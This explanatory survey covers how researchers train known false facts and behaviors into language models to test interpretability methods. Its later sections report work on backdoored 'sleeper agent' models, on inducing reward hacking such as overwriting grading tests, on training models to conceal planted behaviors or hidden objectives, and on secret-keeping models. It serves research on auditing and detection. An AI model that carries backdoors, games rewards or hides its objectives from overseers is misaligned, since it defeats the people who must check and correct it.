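# Training known facts and behaviors into large language models to test interpretability methods

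## Why researchers train known content into large language models

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by looking at what happens inside it. Many interpretability methods now target large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one fragment at a time and have billions of adjustable numbers (weights). To test such a method, researchers often train a fact or behavior they choose into a model and then check whether the method can find it. Because they know what they put in, they can tell whether its answer is right. Researchers usually call the altered model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. A plainer name is *planted model*, and the fact or behavior is the *planted content*.

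A common example is a false fact about baking. Cakes typically bake at about 350°F (177°C), but in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on tens of thousands of invented documents consistent with a world in which the usual temperature is 450°F (232°C). Researchers can then check whether an interpretability method finds this false fact in the model.

### The missing answer key

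Interpretability methods are hard to grade on an ordinary model because nobody has a list of the model's true contents. If a method yields the claim that a certain group of weights in a commercial chatbot stores the baking temperature of cakes, the claim may sound reasonable and fit a few follow-up experiments, but researchers can't check it against a known answer. Image classifiers are easier to grade because test photographs come with labels, so researchers can count the errors. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) draws this contrast between judging predictions and judging explanations. It adds that uncovering the true mechanism of a naturally trained model is arguably the whole purpose of interpretability methods, so the mechanism is rarely available beforehand to check explanations against.

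When researchers don't know the true explanation of a model's behavior, they have to test proposed explanations indirectly. They can judge whether an explanation looks sensible, but that favors tidy stories. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns of explanations that are artifacts of "human-imposed narratives", and lists the absence of accepted metrics among the field's main problems. Researchers can also change the part of the model that the explanation identifies and see whether the output changes as predicted. This is better evidence, but *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are several competing definitions of a successful prediction and several ways of switching a part off, and that they give different results. To learn which procedure picks out true explanations, researchers need models whose true explanations they already know.

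Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compared developing interpretability methods without known answers to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape. As an example of what goes wrong, they cited "induction heads", a proposed mechanism by which language models pick up patterns from the text in front of them. Researchers had studied induction heads carefully, but later work found that the hypothesis needed amending even for small, simplified networks.

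### Building the whole network, or adding one thing to it

Lindner and colleagues built a compiler, Tracr, that translates a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers therefore know in advance what the network computes. One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are *x*. The compiled network uses 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one marks whether the current letter is an *x*, and one holds the running share. A method meant to recover the computation has clearly failed if it misses those last two numbers.

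Compiled networks are very different from networks trained in the usual way. Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero and every quantity has its own dimension, whereas the prevailing view is that trained networks pack many features into overlapping directions ("superposition"). They therefore trained new small networks to follow known programs. During training, they replaced some of a network's internal values with those from a different input, made the matching replacement in the program, and penalized the network when the two outputs disagreed. They also penalized it when parts with no counterpart in the program affected the output. The collection now has 86 small transformers with known circuits, which are the sets of components that carry out a computation. A test on 16 of them gave clear evidence for ranking one circuit-finding method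 above another, where an earlier comparison had been inconclusive.

These networks remain tiny, and each does a single task. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model, and advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings on synthetic transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones. Making a compiled network more realistic can also change its mechanism, so that the original program no longer describes it accurately. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting network into fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean the same direction). The compressed network apparently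 encoded one variable differently.

To plant content, researchers take a finished model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and train one addition into it. This preserves most of what makes the model hard to study: its size, its command of real language, and the mass of other knowledge from which a method must pick out the addition. A technique that works on a toy network with 14 numbers per position may be useless on a model with several thousand, and researchers can't find that out by testing on the toy network. In exchange, they accept from the start that they won't know the mechanism. If they train the model to give a temperature as 450°F instead of 350°F, they don't know which layers carry the temperature or whether the old value is still somewhere in the model.

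*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) states that tests on planted models tell us about interpretability methods in general only if planted models are representative enough of the models that companies deploy. If planted facts are easier to find than natural ones, a method can pass on the cake model and fail on a deployed one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for both a wider suite of networks with known explanations and a set of shared model organisms that the community understands deeply. Using both seems right, since their weaknesses are nearly opposite.

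### Layers, activations and the stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and its vectors have 8,192 entries. The vector at layer ℓ and token j is an *activation*, written h(ℓ, j). Activations depend on the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same whenever it runs. Every layer reads from and adds to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores.

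Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and acquires most of its factual knowledge, including ordinary cake recipes. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually called *narrow fine-tuning* when the data concentrate on one topic or behavior. Researchers make most models with planted content by narrowly fine-tuning a model that has already gone through post-training.

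Updating all 70 billion weights takes a lot of computation, so researchers often train a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) instead. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, a full update involves about 67 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 64 has about one million. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses this rank for its benchmark of models with hidden behaviors. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which gives the researcher a *reference model* (the same or a closely related model without the planted content) with no extra training.

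### The methods under test

Black-box methods use only the text a model produces, while white-box methods read or change its activations. A few white-box methods appear repeatedly in research on models with planted content.

The simplest method is a *linear probe*. The researcher collects activations for two kinds of input, such as true and false statements, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the activation h comes from one kind and negative when it comes from the other. On the cake model, the researcher can fit a probe to unrelated statements and check whether it classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as true.

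The *logit lens* applies the unembedding to an activation from a middle layer, as though that layer were the last, and produces a ranked list of tokens. If "oven" ranked near the top while the model was reading about tax law, that would be a clue to what the model was trained on. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) also uses a variant called the Jacobian lens, which works better in early layers because it corrects for changes in representation from layer to layer.

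In *steering*, the researcher changes the model's activations as well as reading them. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a chosen vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations and observes how the text changes. If adding a vector turns a joke about a physicist into a recipe, the vector is evidently related to food.

*Sparse autoencoders* are separate networks that address superposition by rebuilding each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, matches one recognizable concept. Many features seem to do so when people inspect them, but Gupta and colleagues caution that the network itself does not necessarily compute with the features people can read.

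An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three sorts: questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and prediction of the tokens just before or after the activations. To use an oracle, the researcher writes a question preceded by placeholder tokens. At each placeholder the procedure adds the foreign activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling v to the same length:

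h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary sentences, which are convenient but hard to check. One confound, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Planted content can avoid this problem. If the prompt never mentions baking, the oracle cannot get 450°F by reconstructing the prompt, so a correct answer has to draw on something that fine-tuning put into the weights.

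*Model diffing* means studying a trained model by comparing it with a reference model. In the simplest version, the researcher runs both models on the same text and subtracts the reference model's activation from the trained model's, giving δ = h(planted) − h(reference). Researchers can apply the logit lens and the activation oracle to δ as they would to a raw activation, and can also use δ as a steering vector. The subtraction removes much of what the two models share, but it requires a suitable earlier version of the model.

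### From planted correlations to planted facts

Researchers were training known content into models before today's language models existed. Lindner and colleagues trace the practice to work on image classifiers. Yang and Kim in 2019, and Adebayo and colleagues in 2020, made the backgrounds of pictures correlate with the labels, and Zhou and colleagues in 2022 reassigned labels to similar effect. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* describes an experiment that applied the idea to text. The researchers replaced the true labels with labels chosen by coin flip, so that the original words predicted nothing, and then edited in words that did correlate with the label. A good explanation method should rank exactly those words highest.

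Computer-security researchers had been studying backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into language models to imitate an assistant that conceals a dangerous goal. One kind of model wrote ordinary code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. They tested whether safety training would remove such behavior, and in many cases it did not.

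Researchers soon used the models to test detection methods as well. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built a linear probe from pairs of texts in which an assistant answers either yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Although the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the planted behavior, the probe separated cases where the model was about to misbehave from cases where it was not, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 50%.) The researchers attributed this to how prominently the distinction showed in the activations, and left open whether a naturally deceptive model would be as easy to detect.

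In 2025 Marks and colleagues set up a game in which teams of auditors tried to identify a model's hidden objective. The model had been trained to please reward models, the automated graders that developers use in post-training. Szablewski and colleagues report that teams did identify the objective, and that sparse-autoencoder features were among the evidence. The secret-word models of the same year are much simpler. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced a model that plays the party game Taboo, giving hints toward a secret word without ever saying it. The secret is a single token, so scoring is easy. The paper describes this as a relatively simple form of hidden knowledge, yet none of the methods it tested came close to perfect accuracy.

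A model trained on a false fact doesn't need to hide it. The cake model is meant to say 450°F when someone asks for the baking temperature. The model is interesting because the original model had already learned the true temperature, which conflicts with the planted one. Researchers can also test the false fact's consequences without naming it, as when Slocum and colleagues had models write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance.

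Researchers have trained cake models of very different sizes. Slocum and colleagues worked mainly with the 70-billion-weight Llama, while *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes a cake model with one billion weights. Szablewski and colleagues trained eight false baking facts into two models of about that size, using several *training recipes*, or combinations of data, training objective and training stage. The shared example helps in comparing studies, though cake models from different papers can differ in size, recipe and the exact list of falsehoods.

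## How facts and behaviors are trained in

To plant a false fact, researchers usually have a language model write thousands of documents in which the fact is true, then train the target model on them as if they were more pretraining text. This is called *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF). *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025) described the version that much later work adapts. Most of that version comes from earlier pipelines, including the one used for the auditing game of Marks and colleagues, but it adds a revision step.

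### Writing the documents

The researcher starts with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world where the false fact is true. In one about baking cakes, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract to the batter along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. Wang and colleagues paired each false context with a true one (350°F, butter at room temperature) and generated test questions from the pair.

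A universe context also supplies evidence for the fact. Slocum and colleagues include an example for the false claim that financial traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios. It has an invented discoverer, Dr. Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades, and brain scans that explain the effect. Such detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions that a one-line claim leaves open. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square leaves open whether the length of the year would change. Without an agreed answer, different documents could easily contradict each other.

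A language model then summarizes the context as a list of key facts. For each fact, it brainstorms types of document that might naturally mention it. For the cake example, these might include a cookbook chapter, a culinary-school handout and a review of a commercial oven. The model expands each type into more specific ideas, such as a handout that explains to first-week apprentices why the school's ovens run at 450°F. It writes one or more full documents for each idea, then critiques and rewrites them.

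*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adapts the pipeline to train a model to put a particular marker in its outputs. It uses 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact, 40 ideas for each type, and between 1 and 10 documents for each idea. That makes 33,000 ideas and, at an average of five or six documents per idea, about 180,000 documents.

Wang and colleagues initially reported that the revision step substantially strengthened the planted fact. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context. The drafts were therefore sometimes inconsistent, and revision was correcting them. Once the bug was fixed, revision helped less. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision helped and that a second made no difference or did slight harm.

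### Training on the documents

Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each fact, at about 500 tokens per document. These 20 million tokens cost roughly $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web documents and put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. Both measures make the model less likely to bring up a fact's topic, such as baking, when nobody has asked about it.

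They then trained a rank-64 adapter on Llama 3.3 70B for one pass over the documents. The loss (the quantity that training reduces) is nearly the same as in pretraining. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, it is

L = − Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The mask mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the tag and 1 for every other token. The model therefore sees the tag before each synthetic document but gets no training in producing it.

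The trained model gives the false temperature when a user asks for it in a chat, even though nothing in these documents looks like a conversation with an assistant. It also uses the planted fact in tasks such as writing code, which differ even more from the training text.

Later studies vary the amounts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 25 models, each trained for one pass on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

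### What determines whether a fact is learned

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to favor the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For fairly plausible facts, 10,000 documents were enough for high scores on direct questions, but more documents kept helping with facts they classed as "egregious".

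The cake fact belongs to the egregious class, alongside inverse-cube gravity and a Great Wall of China that continues under the Pacific. It is therefore one of the harder facts to plant, although it is also one of the most common examples. Planting an obscure event from 2022 probably takes much less text.

Repeating documents during training can reduce the number that need to be generated. When Slocum and colleagues used fewer unique documents over more passes, keeping the number of training steps fixed, models learned plausible facts just as well but egregious ones less well. For the egregious claim that programmers routinely skip code marked with an "ignore below" comment, the share of answers to open-ended questions that matched the claim fell from 80% with 40,000 unique documents to 50% with 2,000.

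To find out which qualities of the documents matter, the researchers started with a poor set that contained contradictions, vague statements and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude revise it with a different emphasis each time. Removing statements that contradicted the universe context helped substantially, as did stating the false fact more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. The standing of the people quoted hardly mattered, as the results were the same with real institutions, believable fictional ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, but it often made the documents more generic as well, so the cause is unclear.

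The realism of the documents matters little, and even labeling them as false often has no effect. In one experiment, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened the models' belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked to judge them. Telling a model to pretend did prevent learning. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to an assistant) listed the facts, stated that they were false, and told the model to act as though they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed the model's role-playing but not its ordinary assistant character. This explanation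 fits the result, but they did not test it directly.

Document diversity mainly affects how well a model can use a trained-in fact indirectly. One experiment kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were just paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly, such as an estimate where oven temperature is only one of the inputs. A researcher who tests for the fact only by asking for the baking temperature would miss this difference.

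Full documents also taught the false fact better than plain explanatory passages with the same total number of tokens. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents worked about as well as real ones, and sometimes better, for teaching a model true events that happened after its training data ended.

The best predictor of whether a false fact can be trained in is the probability the model assigns to it before training. For each of 24 false facts, Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option, and recorded the log probability it assigned to the false one. This predicted how strongly the trained model would favor the falsehood, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their measures (1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none). Asking the original model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well. The estimate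 is rough because it rests on only 24 facts, but the check is cheap enough to run on a list of candidate facts before paying for the training documents.

### Training on transcripts

In *transcript fine-tuning*, the model is trained on example conversations in which the assistant states the planted fact or shows the planted behavior. In Slocum and colleagues' example for the cake, a user designing a course for apprentice chefs asks for authoritative reading on baking temperatures. The assistant replies that professional bakers universally recognize 450°F, explains that the heat creates a dark crust and a rapid rise, and includes a real textbook, *Professional Baking* by Wayne Gisslen, in its references.

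The loss is the same as for documents except for the mask. Ordinary chat training sets mₜ to 0 for everything the user writes and 1 for the assistant's reply. With this mask, conversations planted false facts less effectively than documents did. When Slocum and colleagues also trained on the user's messages, conversations worked as well as documents. They also used conversations to plant facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, where continued pretraining on plain documents was not available.

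Transcripts work well for training in behaviors because a behavior is easy to demonstrate. To train a model to flatter its users, for example, a researcher might use a transcript in which a user shares a clumsy short story and asks for an honest opinion, and the assistant says the story is ready to publish. The researcher can collect thousands of these transcripts by adding an instruction to flatter to a model's system prompt, recording its conversations, and deleting the instruction before training. A model trained on these transcripts learns to flatter without being told to.

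### Training on preferences

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For the cake, the prompt could be "What temperature should I use for a sponge cake?", the chosen response "Preheat the oven to 450°F", and the rejected response "Preheat the oven to 350°F". Transcript training on the same prompt would only raise the probability of the 450°F answer, whereas DPO also trains directly against the correct answer of 350°F.

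Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. DPO compares the model being trained, p, with a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start, p₀:

L = − log σ( β · [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much weight a change from the frozen copy gets. At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the 450°F answer ten times as likely as before and the 350°F answer a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49 with β = 0.1, a common setting.

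The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. It can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer loses probability faster. Researchers who plant content with DPO should therefore check what the model generates and not rely on the loss. DPO is a standard part of post-training, so they can add their answer pairs to a model's normal preference data instead of training on them separately afterwards.

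### Planting a behavior by describing it

Training on documents can teach a model behaviors as well as facts, even if the documents contain no example of the behavior. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive phone review from a list of specifications might exaggerate the phone's features and leave out the reported faults.

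Researchers generated two sets of documents. One described a fictional setting in which Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other a setting in which Claude never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it and used the relevant keywords about equally often, so a difference between models trained on them is hard to attribute to exposure to the vocabulary alone. The researchers trained several pretrained models for three passes on one set or the other (149.9 million tokens for the first and 92.3 million for the second).

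In the largest model of an internal series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In a Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% and fell to 2.9%. But one mid-sized model did not hack more after the first set, and the smallest did not hack less after the second. The absolute rates are also hard to interpret because some grading criteria were vague enough for a harmless response to meet them.

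The models' written reasoning changed more. The share of responses in which the largest model reasoned about maximizing its reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the first set. It also rose after the second set, to 2.2%, apparently because some of those documents included an unintended claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward.

Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models further training. After a minimal stage that rewarded only correct formatting, the model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests grading its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on neither set. More realistic post-training reduced this behavior to about zero and left only small differences in milder forms of reward hacking. However, some of the influence may remain even when it doesn't show in behavior. In another experiment, they used supervised training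 to reduce reward-seeking to very low levels, then trained the models in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. The models originally trained on the first set showed substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

Hu and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and named the large volume of text as a key limitation. The low rates are also a problem for testing interpretability methods, because there is very little behavior to explain when a model hacks 9% of the time and its unaltered version does so 5% of the time.

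Two later studies used documents to influence what a model learns from other training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a developer's statement of how its model should behave, before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to hack rewards sometimes becomes harmful in unrelated ways too. About 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their training environments, but they did not prevent the misalignment. Documents can evidently change how a model generalizes, but researchers can't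 assume that they will do so in the way intended.

### Training a model not to admit its behavior

A model often reveals its planted behavior when asked, which makes an audit too easy. Some researchers therefore add a second stage of training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which repeats the procedure of the AuditBench benchmark, calls the two stages installation and concealment. The concealment data train the model not to admit the behavior, but they also include transcripts that show the behavior so that the model retains it.

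For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to hide its planted behavior. One uses only examples of good answers, and the other uses KTO, a method that trains on individual responses labeled desirable or undesirable. KTO hid the behaviors better, which suggests that training needs to penalize admissions as well as show denials. Models that learned a behavior from documents still disclosed it more readily than models that learned it from transcripts. A plausible reason is that the documents describe the behavior in words the model can repeat, while the transcripts only demonstrate it.

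### Editing the weights directly

Researchers can also change a fact without training on any text about it. Weight-editing methods calculate a change to a particular part of the network that should replace one association with another. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a leading method of this type. It takes a sentence with a subject, an old object and a new one, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F".

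AlphaEdit works inside the MLP, a block in each layer that transforms every token's vector separately. It treats one of the block's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject (the "key") goes in, and a vector v that represents the associated information (the "value") comes out, so Wk = v. The procedure first searches for a layer that appears to hold the existing fact. It then collects activations at that layer for the subject and for the old and new objects. Finally it looks for a change Δ that satisfies two conditions:

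(W + Δ)k = v_new and ΔK₀ ≈ 0

The first condition links cake baking to 450°F. In the second, K₀ is a collection of vectors from other text, here 20,000 samples from Wikipedia. If Δ maps all of them to zero, the matrix's outputs for them don't change, so the edit should not affect other knowledge.

AlphaEdit suits a fact like "The capital of France is Paris", whose subject and object are both short. The cake world contains a temperature, a kind of butter, an amount of vanilla and several odd ingredients, with reasons for them. To use AlphaEdit on such a world, Slocum and colleagues had to break the universe context into single-sentence claims and rewrite each one so that one object replaced another. Many claims did not fit this form easily. For example, one claim from their false fact about a 2022 vote in Kansas was that the state's abortion amendment had won narrowly, by 52% to 48%. Its subject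 and object are both phrases of several words, but the method works best with single words.

A shortened sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect the claim with the other edits. The longer version identifies it, but AlphaEdit takes its key from the activation at the subject's last token, which also carries information about everything earlier in the sentence. The edit then attaches the new value to the whole wording instead of to the amendment, and may have no effect when someone mentions the amendment in other words.

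The edited models often learned one part or consequence of a false fact without the rest. Generating more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help. Training on synthetic documents avoids this problem because ordinary prose can describe how the parts of a story fit together, and 40,000 documents describe it in many different ways.

One advantage of editing for interpretability research is that the researcher knows exactly which matrix changed. Fine-tuning usually spreads its changes more widely, but researchers can make them very small. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the adapter's rank from 64 to 1, the lowest possible, one pass over the documents planted the facts much less strongly, but ten passes planted them strongly again.

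## What is known about a planted model, and how methods are scored against it

Researchers who plant a fact in a model have all the training data and can measure the resulting behavior, but they don't know the mechanism inside the model that produces it. They can therefore mark an interpretability method's claims about the data or the behavior right or wrong, but not its claims about the mechanism.

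### What researchers can check on the cake model

For the model that learned to bake cakes at 450°F, the claims divide like this:

| Claim about the cake model | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|
| Its training text was about baking | Read the training documents |
| The text gave 450°F as the usual temperature | Read the training documents |
| It tells users to bake cakes at 450°F | Ask it many times and count |
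| It uses 450°F when writing code for a smart oven | Set the task many times and count |
| Layers 30 to 40 store the temperature | No known answer to compare with |

One method might reveal only that the model has something to do with baking, while another reveals the false temperature itself. Researchers can score both answers, and some give partial credit. In the steering test of Szablewski and colleagues, a language model that isn't told the planted content compares text generated with and without steering, then guesses what was planted. A second language model, which is given the planted content, rates the guess from 1 to 5 for relevance. For the logit lens, the researchers skip the guess and add up the probabilities of tokens relevant to the planted content. This test is easier to pass because the scorer already knows which tokens to look for, whereas an auditor who knew nothing about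 the model might not pick "oven" out of a long list of unrelated words.

Researchers can have all of a model's training data and still overlook problems in it. Sheshadri and colleagues, who built the AuditBench models, found that about 11% of the examples in their KTO concealment data trained the assistant to write the user's next message. The affected models sometimes finished an answer and then invented a reply from the user. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so their final figures differ from those they announced in March 2026.

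The usual measure of a planted behavior is its *expression rate*, the share of responses to relevant prompts in which the behavior appears. This rate depends on the prompts and the grader. For false facts, Slocum and colleagues have a language model judge whether each answer fits the false fact better than the true one, and they leave out ambiguous answers. A score of 90% means that 90% of the remaining answers fit the false fact better. This method can exclude many answers. On open-ended questions about events after the model's training data ended, the planted models declined to answer about 20% of the time and the original model about 50%.

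Researchers have no such check for the mechanism. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows which weights fine-tuning changed, but those changes work together with billions of original weights. If a method attributes the temperature to layers 30 to 40, researchers have to test that claim indirectly, as they would in an ordinary model, for example by disabling those layers.

The answer key also covers only the planted item, not the original model's other habits. If an auditor reports that the cake model flatters its users, this may well be true, because the original model may have flattered them too. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their benchmark. They count an audit as successful if the planted behavior is among the auditor's guesses, without penalizing the other guesses. This score measures how often a method finds what researchers put in, but gives little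 information about how often it raises false alarms.

### From a good score to trust in a method

Suppose an activation oracle identifies the false temperature in 80 out of 100 attempts. A researcher would like to conclude that it could also find a false belief that a deployed model picked up in ordinary training. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The planted content is really in the model.
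2. The model represents it as it would represent the same content learned naturally.
3. Nothing else about the model gives the content away or hides it.
4. The result would be the same in a model of a different size.

A good method can get a bad score if training failed to plant the content. For example, a researcher might train on too few documents, so that the model still answers 350°F instead of the planted 450°F. An oracle that finds no trace of 450°F is then correct, but the researcher marks it as a failure. Researchers can guard against this by measuring the model's behavior before they score any method.

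It is much harder to establish whether the model represents planted content naturally, because the mechanism is unknown. If fine-tuning stores the false temperature in an unusually strong or isolated form, methods will find it more easily than a natural belief. The planted belief could also be harder to find than a natural one, if some trace of the true temperature interferes with a method that would work on an uncontested fact.

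Even naturally represented content can be too easy to find if the model's other behavior reveals it. Szablewski and colleagues planted a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. With some of the models trained on documents, an investigator could partly guess this tendency from ordinary responses to unrelated prompts alone, so the researchers excluded those models from their main results. Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted content. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier studies that built planted models, none of which fully reported whether the models could still hold a normal conversation.

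A method may work better or worse on larger models, so its success or failure on the smallest cake model may not hold for the largest one or for even larger models.

Researchers can make weaker assumptions if they only want to know which of two methods is better. An unusually easy model raises both scores but may leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking could still change, because a flaw can help one method more than another. For example, strong traces in the activations would help the logit lens but not an auditor who can only chat with the model.

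### Cloud and Slocum's objection

In a 2025 note on narrow fine-tuning, Cloud and Slocum gave general reasons to doubt that planted content resembles natural content and that the rest of the model stays normal. If every training example is about cakes, for instance, the loss measures only how well the model handles text about cakes. Odd behavior in other areas can appear without raising the loss, so training doesn't correct it. Narrow training can also make the model overrepresent cake-related concepts, which may then influence its answers on other subjects. Cloud and Slocum also suspected that content learned this way holds up less well when the context changes and carries over less well to related tasks.

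Slocum had hoped to use models with planted false facts as test cases for audits, but the models sometimes mentioned the facts in loosely related conversations, which made the audits too easy. Two colleagues applied the logit lens and found signs of the false facts in the middle layers before anyone had asked a relevant question. When Slocum added generic text to the training data, the models still treated the facts as true, but the facts appeared less prominent. These observations were informal, but researchers have since measured the effect in activation differences.

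Cloud and Slocum also gave reasons not to dismiss narrow fine-tuning. Researchers who understand a phenomenon well enough may be able to predict how it carries over to other kinds of training. Some deployed models are narrow fine-tunes, because companies let customers train models on their own data. And a future model with a harmful goal might represent the goal prominently even when it isn't acting on it, in which case conspicuous planted models would be realistic. This last possibility is a good reason to keep some conspicuous models in a test set, but not to assume they are typical, since nobody has such a future model to compare them with.

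### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues set up a game to test a whole audit. Four teams looked for the objective of a model that had been trained to seek high scores from reward models. The model had also learned to conceal this objective, but three of the teams found it.

This shows that people can find a concealed objective in a planted model, but four teams are too few to rank the tools they used. Teams also differ in skill, and no team can repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives these as reasons to replace human auditors with language models, which can repeat an audit from scratch as often as researchers like.

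Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the model, analyze its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, it used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then checked. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Because the agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

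Winning depended mainly on interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data. The search complicates the result because the training data are one of the answer keys, so an auditor who can search them has access to part of the answer. The researchers also used this game while developing the agent, and warn that the agent's scores on it may therefore be unrepresentative.

Another of their agents holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many transcripts of possibly concerning behavior it produced, and the score doesn't include that work.

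### Models that keep a secret

The Marks model's hidden objective was complicated to plant. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* presents its Taboo model, which gives hints for a secret word, as a simpler alternative that other researchers can reproduce with small models and without large synthetic datasets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to three families of models that use a piece of information but deny having it.

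Their Taboo models learned the word "gold", "moon" or "flag" from 300 conversations. In the second family, the model learned the user's gender from 500 questions, on topics such as health guidelines, with answers that suited only a woman or only a man. Both families use Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. The third uses Llama with 70 billion weights. It learned from 43,000 examples to follow an instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish or in three sentences, without revealing it. The instructions were written in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols.

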